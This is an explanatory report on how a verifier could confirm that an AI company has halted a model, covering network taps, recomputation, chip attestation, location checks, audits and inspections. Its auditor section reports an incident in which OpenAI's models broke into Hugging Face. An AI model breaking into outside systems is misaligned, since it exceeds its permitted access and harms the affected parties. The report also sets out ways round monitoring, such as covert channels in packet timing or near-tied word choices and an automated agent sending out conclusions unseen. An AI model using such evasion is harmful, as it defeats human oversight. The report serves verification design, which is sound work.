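To find out which model is answering, the verifier needs evidence about the requests and answers themselves. A network tap can provide it by copying the data that passes through a cable. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* proposes that the tap keep only a time stamp, some addressing information and a hash of the contents. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes completely if even one bit of the data changes. The owner stores the original messages, and the verifier can later demand some of them and check them against the hashes.

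This arrangement lets the verifier hold evidence without reading anyone's messages. The owner can attach a second tap to the verifier's equipment to confirm that only hashes and time stamps leave the building.

The best place for a tap is on the cables that connect the data center to the outside, because all requests from customers, and from staff working outside the building, must pass through them. The volume of text is small. Cankaya calculates that 256 chips serving a language model send out about 0.77 gigabits per second, and that a data center with 200,000 chips would send about 600. Even if the real traffic were 100 times greater, the equipment for the tap would cost about $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for the data center.

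Other taps, on the cables between the chips and the storage system, could record which weights the chips load. These taps would cost about 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the data center's price. They would miss a model already in the chips' memory when the verifier installed the taps, or one that the owner kept on a disk inside a server.

The links between chips are the hardest to tap. They carry so much data that Cankaya expects a verifier to record only random samples, at a cost of 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data center's price. The shortest links also use copper wire, and tapping those would require help from the companies that make the equipment. Some Nvidia racks connect 72 chips with copper. By the earlier calculation, 50 chips could serve a company's best 100 researchers, so a supposedly halted model could run for them inside one rack without its internal traffic crossing an optical cable.

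A cheat could also hide messages in permitted traffic, for example in the exact timing of data packets. Taps that hold and resend the data can remove most of these hidden messages. Cankaya roughly estimates that 100 bits per second might still get through, and calls this the most important unknown for taps on the outside links. At four bytes per token, that is about three tokens per second, or 270,000 a day. This is far too little for 2,000 researchers who need 2 million tokens per second, but an automated agent could work inside the data center for days and send out only its conclusions.

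### Rerunning a sample

The tap's record shows that an answer left the building but not which model wrote it. To find that out, the verifier reruns some of the requests, a method called recomputation. In a selective halt it could work like this:

1. The owner lists the models that may still run and gives the verifier a hash of each one's weights.
2. The taps record a hash of every request and answer, and the owner stores the originals.
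3. The verifier later picks some of these records at random. The owner loads the original messages and the declared weights into a secure group of computers, which checks them against the hashes.
4. These computers rerun the requests and compare the new answers with the original ones.
5. They report only what the two sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether the sample passed.

The computers in the third step have to satisfy two parties that distrust each other's chips. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes doing the calculations more than once, cross-checking the results and physically guarding the equipment. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit.)

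If the halted model still wrote 1 percent of all answers, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Unlike a test from outside, this sample also covers answers to favored customers and staff.

The verifier must also check that a permitted model isn't the halted one with a new name and a little extra training. Comparing hashes wouldn't reveal this, because any retraining changes the hash, but the secure computers could compare the two models' weights directly. To confirm that the owner had supplied the real halted model, they could give it the questions whose answers the verifier had archived before the halt and check that its answers match.

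Recomputation is difficult because the same model doesn't always give exactly the same answer. Chips round their results, and the order of the calculations can affect the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. The order can change with the type of chip and with how many requests it is processing together. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, such a difference can change which word the model produces, and so the rest of the answer.

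The rerun answer may therefore have a completely different hash even if the owner was honest. For text, the verifier can check the hash against the stored original and then judge whether the declared model would plausibly have chosen each word in that original. Data passing between chips is too bulky to store in full, so Cankaya suggests that the taps keep the sampled data itself. The owner could instead record the exact running conditions and reproduce the calculation bit for bit, but Cankaya considers this more speculative.

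Tolerating small differences lets the owner encode a secret message by choosing between words that are nearly tied. The message could be output from the supposedly halted model.

Rerunning declared work also can't reveal work that the owner never declared, so the verifier has to account for the rest of each chip's time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three measures, at least one of which would be needed to slow training substantially. The first is proof that accounts for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation. The second is wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, and the third is rerunning outputs precisely enough to shrink the hidden channel below 0.01 percent. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. The 95 percent threshold would also be too loose to verify a halt in the use of AI, because a few hundred unexplained chips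 could break the halt.

### Checking only inference

Many designers of these systems want to begin with inference-only verification, which checks that the monitored chips do nothing but run permitted models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that this could support a coordinated global pause on training. She considers it arguably harder to check that training stays within agreed limits, which is the alternative. She cites AI 2040, a plan to verify inference first and training later.

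The approach works well for a selective halt because the two sides can leave the halted model off the permitted list. Each request is also a small, separate job that the verifier can rerun, and companies can keep earning money from their other models.

On 1 December Lui nevertheless warned against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, though she did not call it useless or argue for going straight to verifying training. Her warning matters for a halt in use for at least two reasons. First, inference-only verification requires all training on the monitored chips to stop, and a government that wants only to switch off one dangerous model may refuse to accept that. Second, if the two sides allow training but don't check it, a company could run the halted model inside a supposed training job. Reinforcement learning would make this easy to hide, since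 it involves running a model many times to produce practice answers.

### Equipment available by late 2026

By late 2026 researchers had tested some parts of a verification system, but nobody appears to have shown a complete one working in a large AI data center. Amodo Design, an engineering company, hosts chips fitted with sensors for outside researchers to use. Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson made their recordings on an H200 there. Amodo's engineers also advised Cankaya on network taps and have begun their own research on them. Lui lists the company's work among recent advances in inference-only verification.

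The parts for taps on outside links already exist. Stock exchanges use similar devices to record trades, and the German exchange has installed dozens. Cankaya thinks a small demonstration could be built with off-the-shelf parts and suggests starting with inference. The designs are changing quickly. In an update to the system overview, Cankaya said the latest version was already outdated, partly because zero-knowledge proofs had turned out to be more practical than expected. Such a proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the data in it. Cankaya also saw promise in less intrusive ways of collecting evidence than taps.

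The field is small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on the technology. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that just over 100 people attended a May workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems, which covered recomputation and physical sensors.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference. Fifteen already had some supporting commercial technology, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself.

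### Why a full power-down is simpler

A verifier needs much less equipment if the two sides agree to power down whole data centers:

| | Full power-down | Selective halt |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A meter on each supply line and generator | Sensors throughout the building, with a reference for every permitted job |
| Network | No taps | Taps on all outside links and on storage |
| Trusted computers | None | A secure group of computers to rerun samples |
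| Secrets involved | None | Weights and messages enter the secure computers |
| Suspicious sign | Almost any unexplained power use | Any departure from the declared work |

Power measurements can also verify a full shutdown much more precisely than idling. An A100 chip uses at least 63 watts whenever it is on, so at a site that should be completely off, an unexplained 10 kilowatts could keep at most about 160 of these chips switched on. If the owner leaves 100,000 chips idling, the uncertainty of about 41 watts per chip adds up to 4.1 megawatts. By the earlier estimate of 5 percent, that could hide the work of about 5,000 chips, five times what the hypothetical company needed for its 2,000 researchers. This is only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and did not extend their limit to whole sites.

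False alarms also multiply in a selective halt. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at the same rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. The verifier would have to combine readings from many chips or demand much stronger evidence before investigating.

Lifland argues that nearly every restriction milder than shutting off the chips requires verified accounts of how companies use them. The tools for that aren't ready. A self-described non-expert who writes as David (in Somerville) therefore says in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that if governments agreed on a training pause now, they would probably have to switch off whole data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check them. The data centers could turn back on once better tools were ready.

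Starting with a full power-down would also make a later selective halt easier to verify. Cutting the power clears the chips' working memory, so if the verifier installs storage taps and removes the servers' own disks before the restart, the taps will record every model that the chips load. The verifier can also watch the first permitted jobs run and record the current they draw before the owner can mix in anything else.

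## Can AI chips prove that they are not running a given model?

Many recent AI chips can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement about some of the software they are running. A verifier would like to use attestations because the evidence comes from inside the chip, where external sensors can't reach. Baker and colleagues think security features in the chips could ultimately leave smaller margins of error than any other kind of verification. But companies built today's features for another purpose, and the attestations don't identify the model.

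### How attestation works

Attestation relies on two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The chip keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't forge one. A typical attestation works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in each chip and issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
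2. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Engineers call these hashes measurements. With a related feature, secure boot, the chip also refuses to run firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed.
3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the random number together with its measurements. The owner therefore can't reuse a report saved from an earlier day.
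5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurements with those of approved firmware.

If everything matches and the private key is still secret, the verifier knows that a genuine chip started with approved firmware. An owner who extracted the key could sign false reports on any computer. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key, and the inspected party has physical access to all its chips.

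### What Confidential Computing reports

Nvidia offers attestation as part of Confidential Computing, a set of features that protects customers who rent chips. A hospital, for example, may want to analyze patient records on a cloud company's chips without letting the company's staff read them. Confidential Computing encrypts the records whenever they leave the protected hardware. Before sending anything, the hospital can ask for a report on the chip's identity, firmware and security settings.

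Nvidia runs an online service that compares the measurements with its own lists of expected values and sends the customer the result. The customer doesn't have to interpret the measurements, but relies on Nvidia to check them.

The chip's report doesn't cover the weights, because the customer loads them as ordinary data after the chip has started. Two chips with the same firmware give the same measurements even if one is running a halted model and the other a weather model. A customer could add software that also measures the weights, but after a halt the customer is often the party being inspected. In that case, the encryption makes verification harder by hiding the work from everyone except that party.

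Attestation is better suited to showing that a particular model is running than to showing that it isn't. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to confirm that the developer deployed the same model that inspectors tested. After a rollback, a company could also use it to show that a certain group of servers was running the older model. Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced state.

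### From one chip to all of them

To confirm that a company has halted a model, the verifier needs a report from every chip that could run it. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and 98,000 of them send flawless reports, but the other 2,000 are too old to sign reports or are away for repair. That is twice as many chips as the hypothetical company needed to keep a withdrawn model running for its 2,000 researchers. The reports also have to cover the same period. If the verifier checks one building on Monday and another on Tuesday, the owner can move the model between them.

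The verifier must also know that the list of chips is complete. Attestation can't establish this, because the verifier can't request attestation from a chip it doesn't know about, such as a smuggled one. Chips from different manufacturers also have different keys and certificates, so the verifier needs a trustworthy check for each manufacturer.

Even with a report from every chip, the verifier has to recognize the halted model after its owner has altered it. Banning the hash of its weights wouldn't work, because compression changes the hash just as retraining does. An owner can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, for example by rounding 0.7312 to 0.75, and still get similar answers. Other changes alter the file without affecting the answers at all. For example, if part of a model calculates 2a + 3b, the owner can store it as 3b + 2a.

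A list of permitted models works much better than a list of banned ones, because altering the halted model doesn't put it on the permitted list. The verifier then has to compare weights, as described earlier, only when the owner asks to add a model. The comparison would have to work even if the halted model's parts had been rearranged.

Comparing weights would not catch a new model trained to imitate the halted model's answers, a technique called distillation, because the new model's weights might have little in common with the original's. The two sides would have to agree in advance whether such an imitation counts as the halted model, and would probably have to judge it by what it can do.

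The permitted list also works only if the chip's software can identify which data are weights. Otherwise, an owner could declare a weather program and then load the halted model disguised as weather data. Baker and colleagues list this among the open research problems. Even if the system software is trustworthy, researchers still have to work out how to verify which code a chip is running and where its models and data are, when the owner may be disguising them.

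### Logs, licenses, secure processors and memory checks

Researchers have proposed several ways to learn more from a chip than which firmware it runs. The most direct is a signed workload log. Each time a job started, trusted software on the chip would record the hashes of the program and the weights, then sign the entry. The software would also number the entries consecutively, so the verifier would notice a gap if the owner deleted one. Baker and colleagues suggest analyzing such records confidentially, so that the verifier could learn whether a banned model had run without seeing the owner's other work. But the log would still look complete if the owner found a way to start a job that the software didn't record.

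Expiring licenses would stop the chips instead of recording what they do. Each chip would need a new signed permit periodically to keep working. To begin a halt, the issuer would stop sending permits, and each chip would stop when its current one expired. This could work even on chips at a site the verifier had never found, as long as the chips had the feature and nobody had disabled it.

If permits last 30 days, some chips could keep running for almost a month after the halt begins. One-day permits would stop the chips sooner, but a network fault could shut down an honest operator's whole data center. A permit could instead allow a fixed number of operations, so that the owner couldn't extend it by resetting the chip's clock. Either way, a simple license stops all of a chip's work, so it suits a full power-down better than the halt of one model.

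It is hard to decide who should issue the permits. If the inspected party can renew them alone, the permits don't hold it to the halt. If its rival also has to sign, the rival can shut down the inspected party's data centers at any time by refusing. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For instance, the chips could keep running until both governments signed an order to stop. But the owner could then block the order by disconnecting the chips from the network.

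Another proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a separate secure processor beside each AI chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a processor that can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the chip connects to. An enclosure around the equipment could destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

In a selective halt, the processor could take snapshots of its memory at random times and report only whether they matched a permitted model. Suppose the owner loads the halted model for one hour a day. Each snapshot has a 1 in 24 chance of catching it, so 72 snapshots over three days would have about a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once (1 − (23/24)⁷²). This assumes that the owner can't predict the snapshots or clear the memory in time.

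In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. In 2025 Baker and colleagues also thought that some devices of this kind could be added to existing chips, but that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

A verifier could also check a chip's memory without relying on a secret key, by filling the space where a hidden model might be. Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and the declared model takes up 60. After checking those 60 gigabytes, the verifier sends 20 gigabytes of random data, which the owner can't compress. It then requests randomly chosen pieces of that data, allowing too little time to fetch them from anywhere else. If 5 gigabytes of a hidden model are still in memory, a quarter of the random data won't fit. Twenty requests would reveal that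 data is missing with probability 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7 percent.

A memory check covers only the moment it takes place. The owner could move the hidden model to a disk before the check and load it again afterward. A connection of 50 gigabytes per second could refill the whole memory in less than two seconds. The verifier would therefore have to cut the chip off from other storage or tap the connection.

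The proposals differ in what they could prove, whether existing chips could support them, and how a dishonest manufacturer could defeat them:

| Proposal | What it could prove about a halt | Could existing chips do it? | What a dishonest manufacturer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed workload logs | The reporting chips loaded only permitted models | Some can sign reports, but trusted software to log every job is still missing | Certify false keys, or sign firmware that omits some jobs |
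| Expiring licenses | The licensed chips have stopped working | Probably not securely enough to resist a state | Build in a way around the license |
| FlexHEG | Memory held only permitted models whenever the secure processor checked | Possibly, with added hardware | Hide part of the memory from the secure processor |
| Filling the memory | No undeclared model was in memory during the check | In principle, with the verifier's equipment attached | Give the chip more memory than it declares |

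None of these can rule out a copy of the weights on a disk.

### Nvidia's location tool

Location reporting is the chip verification feature closest to wide use. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and wants to know whether chips sold elsewhere end up there. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described optional software that could use a chip's Confidential Computing features to indicate which country the chip was operating in.

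On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its tool, Fleet Intelligence, for neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia said the tool covers over 100,000 data center GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or how many of its chips are in use.

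That coverage is small compared with the largest data centers. Even if each of the 100,000 covered chips were as powerful as three H100s, they would have less than a third of the computing power Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's Abilene site.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times its signed reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls such servers "landmark servers" and reports a successful demonstration with H100 chips. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

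An owner with the chip's private key could get around this by copying the key to a small computer near the landmark server. The computer would then answer quickly on behalf of a chip in another country. Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that a network of fewer than 500 servers could locate chips worldwide with good accuracy. It also cites an engineer who expected existing chips to need only a firmware update. But Fleet Intelligence may exclude many older chips, because Nvidia supports the tool's attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, according to Voltgrid News.

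Location checks are far too coarse to pick out a building. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a bill to require such checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. According to Voltgrid News, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. This accuracy is usually enough to identify a country, which is what export officials mainly want to know.

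CSET still favors timed signals for enforcing export controls. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers who compared five types of location check. They judged that only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Inspections might compare better for verifying a halt, because an inspector in the building can also see whether the chips are on.

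A chip's location doesn't show what it is doing. A chip in Malaysia could be running the halted model, running a permitted one or sitting idle, and the person using it may be in another country. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* lists power use and temperature among the other data that Fleet Intelligence collects. These readings would show whether a chip was busy, but not which model it was running. TechInformed describes the tool as software that customers install themselves, so a verifier would also have to make sure that the customer couldn't alter the readings.

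Location checks could still help a verifier keep track of chips that are supposed to stay at monitored sites. But the checks are accurate only to 20 miles, so the verifier might not notice if the owner moved some chips to an unmonitored building across town. The method also stops working in a full power-down, because a chip without power can't reply and the verifier can't tell whether the owner has removed it from its rack.

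### Would a rival trust the chips?

A government may refuse to rely on chips designed by a company in the rival country. Chinese officials have already warned Nvidia against adding tracking features and possible backdoors (hidden ways into a system), according to Vietnam Star. They would have even more reason to object to an American chip that inspected its own memory or needed a permit to run.

China would face a different problem if it relied on Nvidia chips to confirm an American halt, because it would be trusting a manufacturer under the authority of the government it was checking. The US government could order Nvidia to certify a private key that was actually stored on an ordinary computer, then use that key to sign any report it wanted. Examining the real chips wouldn't reveal the fraud. The United States would have the same problem if it relied on Chinese chips to verify a halt in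 China.

One response, proposed by Baker and colleagues, is for manufacturers to build thoroughly vetted, open-source designs for secure boot, Confidential Computing and tamper protection into leading AI chips. Both countries could study these designs without the manufacturer publishing the rest of the chip's design. But an open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and the unpublished parts of the chip could still contain a backdoor.

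The two sides could also vet the hardware jointly. Each could install its own private key under the other's supervision, and a report would count only if it carried both signatures, so neither government could certify a false chip alone. Joint vetting would be easier for a small secure processor than for a whole AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors. Inspectors might also have to work in other countries because, as Feldgoise told Tavenner, most of the AI chips sold abroad are American designs made outside the United States.

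The verifier could check what the factory built by scanning the circuits of randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the agreed design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as another unsolved research problem. Even if the scans were perfect, sampling would reliably detect only widespread changes. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips had a backdoor, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only 50 did, the chance would be about 14 percent (1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰), yet by the earlier calculation 50 chips would be enough to serve a company's best 100 researchers.

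The replies are stronger for future chips than for chips already in data centers. A new open design can't change an existing chip, and Baker and colleagues warn that owners may have to replace insecure chips. Until then, the two sides could fit jointly vetted devices around the existing chips, or agree to keep untrusted chips powered off and let inspectors confirm this.

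## Could cloud providers, chip vendors or auditors vouch for a halt?

Two governments that distrust each other's chips could rely instead on outsiders who already know something about how an AI company uses its computing power. A cloud company may rent it chips, a manufacturer sold those chips, an auditor may have a contract to examine its systems, and a regulator can demand documents. Any of them could testify that a halt is real, but each sees only part of the company's work, and most earn money from the company.

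### Cloud providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that companies that rent out computing power should have legal obligations related to AI development and deployment, because governments need ways to verify that developers follow the rules.

How much a cloud provider knows depends on what it sells. If it hosts a developer's model and sells its own customers access to it, it knows which machines run the model, who uses it and how often. It could say with some authority that it had withdrawn the model from its own catalog. But if the developer rents bare machines and loads its own software, the provider knows only which account has which machines, when they are on and how much data they send. It usually can't tell which model weights they hold, and Confidential Computing is designed partly to hide this from the provider.

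A cloud provider's bills may not reveal a halt, because large developers often reserve chips for years and pay whether or not they use them. A developer that has reserved 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each owes $7.2 million a day even if every chip is off, so an unchanged bill doesn't suggest cheating. The provider's scheduling records are better evidence because they show when each machine was on. They could support a claim that a developer had powered down its rented chips, but they might look no different after a selective halt.

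A provider can also vouch only for its own data centers. If a developer rents from three providers and runs a data center of its own, the verifier needs records from all four. The developer might rent more chips through a subsidiary or a friendly company that the verifier doesn't know to ask about. Google largely runs its models in its own data centers, so the provider vouching for a halt there would be the company under inspection.

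### Chip vendors

A manufacturer's sales records are a natural starting point for a list of a company's chips. They become less accurate as chips pass through server makers and distributors, and as owners resell or smuggle some of them.

After a sale, the manufacturer mostly hears about a chip when the owner wants new firmware, a repair or a replacement. These requests could help confirm a full power-down, though a selective halt would hardly change them. If 5 percent of busy chips fail each year, the owner of 100,000 busy chips would need about 420 replacements a month. After a power-down the requests should nearly stop, and the verifier would have good reason to investigate if they continued at the old rate. But 1,000 chips running in secret would produce only about four failures a month, and the owner could replace those from the 99,000 idle chips without telling anyone.

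### Auditors and regulators

An auditor may be able to read the company's logs, which cloud providers and chip vendors normally don't see. But the contract determines which logs the auditor can read, and the company often controls the practical conditions of the audit.

METR's investigation of the July incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, shows how an auditor can depend on the company it is auditing. The models left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments, which METR's small team used AI to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise their token limit, from 40 million per minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million. They spent roughly $400,000 on API credits. OpenAI raised the limits, but a company with something to hide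 could have delayed without openly refusing. The investigators also had to worry about whether the AI doing the reading was reliable.

A halt is in one respect easier to audit than a model's safety. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods used to evaluate them. To check whether a particular model ran last week, an auditor mainly needs records and doesn't have to judge what the model can do. But the auditor does have to know that the records are complete.

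A regulator can compel a company to hand over records that the company would never show a hired auditor, and can also demand the cloud provider's records. But its authority usually ends at the border, and a national regulator works for one of the two governments in the dispute.

### Logging every workload

Lifland's proposal for audited reports on how companies use their chips, known as verified compute allocation disclosures, would give all these witnesses a common set of accounts to check. A week after he published it, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how the reports could work:

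1. The company logs every workload, with the user, the type of chip, the time and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). For inference, the log also names the model and counts the tokens. For research jobs, it records the code, the datasets and any other jobs they start.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. People and AI systems then sort the work into research that improves AI capabilities and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its computing power is idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.
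3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it has classified as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

In their example, capabilities research takes 64 percent of the company's computing power and serving customers takes 21 percent, including 2 percent for work that also feeds back into training. Safeguards against misuse take 4 percent, other research takes 4 percent, and 7 percent is idle.

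Dean and Larsen want to slow the development of new models rather than switch off existing ones. In their slowed-down version of the example, capabilities work, including customer work that feeds into training, falls from 66 to 20 percent, and the share serving customers rises to 51 percent. A company could therefore meet their target while using a model that a rival fears more than it did before. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a pause on improving models by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference.

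Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. Two of the loopholes that worry them most are computing done outside the company and capabilities research classified as something else. Both can grow as staff look for ways around a limit, even if nobody tells an outright lie. Dean and Larsen estimate that additional measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even under significant pressure, but they write in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

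If the 6 percent error is a share of all the company's computing power, the disclosures would be accurate enough for the 15 percent cap on capabilities research that they consider. A company that reported 15 percent might really be using 21 percent, still far less than 66 percent. Under a halt, however, the permitted amount is zero. At a company with 100,000 chips, a 6 percent error could hide 6,000 chips, six times what the hypothetical company needed for its 2,000 researchers. Disclosures of this accuracy could show that a company had stopped using a model on a large scale, but not that it had stopped using it entirely.

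### A disclosure for a halted model

The totals that Dean and Larsen would publish group work by purpose, so a halted model wouldn't be listed in them. Verifying a halt would also require a breakdown by model. The table shows how this might look for a hypothetical company with 100,000 chips, initially divided as in their example. Each figure is the average number of chips over two weeks.

| Use | All work before | Halted model before | All work after | Halted model after |
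|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 21,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Safeguards | 4,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Capabilities research | 64,000 | 9,000 | 66,000 | 0 |
| Other research | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Idle | 7,000 | – | 12,000 | – |

The company has taken the model off 21,900 chips and left it on 100 for safety tests that both sides have agreed to allow. The totals for all work have changed only modestly, because some customers have moved to its other models and its researchers have found new uses for their chips.

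An auditor would have to check more than whether the logs show zero use of the halted model. The 12,000 chips reported as idle might be running, and the 100 chips for safety tests would be enough to serve the model to a small group of researchers. The company might also have logged use of the halted model under another name.

The proposed log would need changes to support such a table. It records which model is used for inference but not for research jobs, so a company could load the halted model inside a research program. An auditor could search the program's code for this, but requiring the company to log every model that any job loads would be simpler. The log also leaves out transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their messages. The auditor would see which model the company says it used for those customers but would have no answers to fingerprint.

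The random sample would need to change too. Dean and Larsen would choose projects in proportion to the computing power they use, but only from work classified as not improving capabilities. If the company hid 1,000 chips' worth of the halted model among the 4,000 chips for other research, a sample of 30 would almost certainly include it, but the sample would always miss the same work hidden in capabilities research. Drawing the 30 from all 100,000 chips would catch the hidden work only about 26 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰).

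Starting with the biggest jobs would not solve this, because a supposedly halted model still running on 50 chips would be near the bottom of the list. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could pick out the jobs using the most computing power and check whether they are capabilities research, which makes sense for research that needs thousands of chips.

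### Conflicts of interest

Many of those who could vouch for a halt would lose money if it were real. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic while renting it chips. If one of these developers stopped running its best model, its cloud provider could lose rental income, and the provider's stake in the developer could fall in value. Nvidia has invested in both developers and sells more chips when demand for AI grows. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, so each can be Anthropic's chip designer, cloud provider and investor at once.

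A cloud provider's financial interests affect how believable its testimony is. If it says its customer has kept to the halt, it may be protecting its investment in that customer. A verifier should take a report of a violation seriously, because the provider is probably risking its own revenue by making it. A competing provider has the opposite motive and might exaggerate violations.

Auditors have a similar problem if the company they audit chooses and pays them, because reporting a violation may lose them the client. Firms that advise on oversight can also profit from it. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes a permanent role for third-party overseers of AI deployment. The consultancy discloses its interest, having helped design and build a controlled computing environment connected with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The paper leaves the rules on accreditation, conflicts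 of interest and liability for others to settle.

Dean and Larsen recommend that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to a channel where false reports carry real legal liability, such as financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if they could be punished for errors. But they accept that executives might still lie, or that employees might conspire without their leaders' knowledge.

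Legal liability would do little to reassure a rival government. If Washington wanted an American company to keep a model running secretly, it probably wouldn't prosecute the company for hiding it. So China would have good reason to doubt an audit that only American courts could enforce, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese audit.

With a joint inspection team, verification doesn't depend on one country's word. Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites through an agency they run together, and the IAEA inspects both countries as well. Under a similar AI agreement, American and Chinese inspectors could check each other's data centers, and a halt would count as verified only if both sides signed the report.

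Requiring two inspectors to sign off reduces missed violations but increases false alarms. Suppose each inspector overlooks a violation 30 percent of the time and wrongly objects to an honest halt 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will overlook a violation 9 percent of the time, but at least one will object to an honest halt almost 10 percent of the time. Detection improves less if both rely on the same incomplete log. An inspector might also refuse to sign for political reasons, or use the visit to steal secrets.

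Inspectors from a third country could settle such disputes, and might be the only people allowed to see the most sensitive records. But they would need to understand frontier AI systems, and few countries with that expertise are independent of both sides. A country that depends on American chips or Chinese trade could come under pressure from that side. The two governments could each reject a few proposed inspectors and pay the rest through a common fund, so that no company could choose its inspectors or stop their pay.

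### Arrangements in late 2026

American companies are about to hire outside auditors, though not to verify a halt. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, form an internal team to check that the controls work, have an independent auditor or evaluator assess them, and make an independent board committee responsible for overseeing all this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

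The accord set no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also promised to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

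The accord doesn't cover a halt. The auditors will assess whether safety controls work, and the published commitments don't require companies to account for their chips or report which models they have stopped running. An auditor might test a company's emergency stop, but that would show only that the company can halt a model. Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest cloud businesses, are not among the six companies, and neither is any Chinese company. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the dates, which is unlikely to make its findings more convincing in Beijing. Still, the companies will soon have outside auditors under contract and could extend those contracts to cover computing records.

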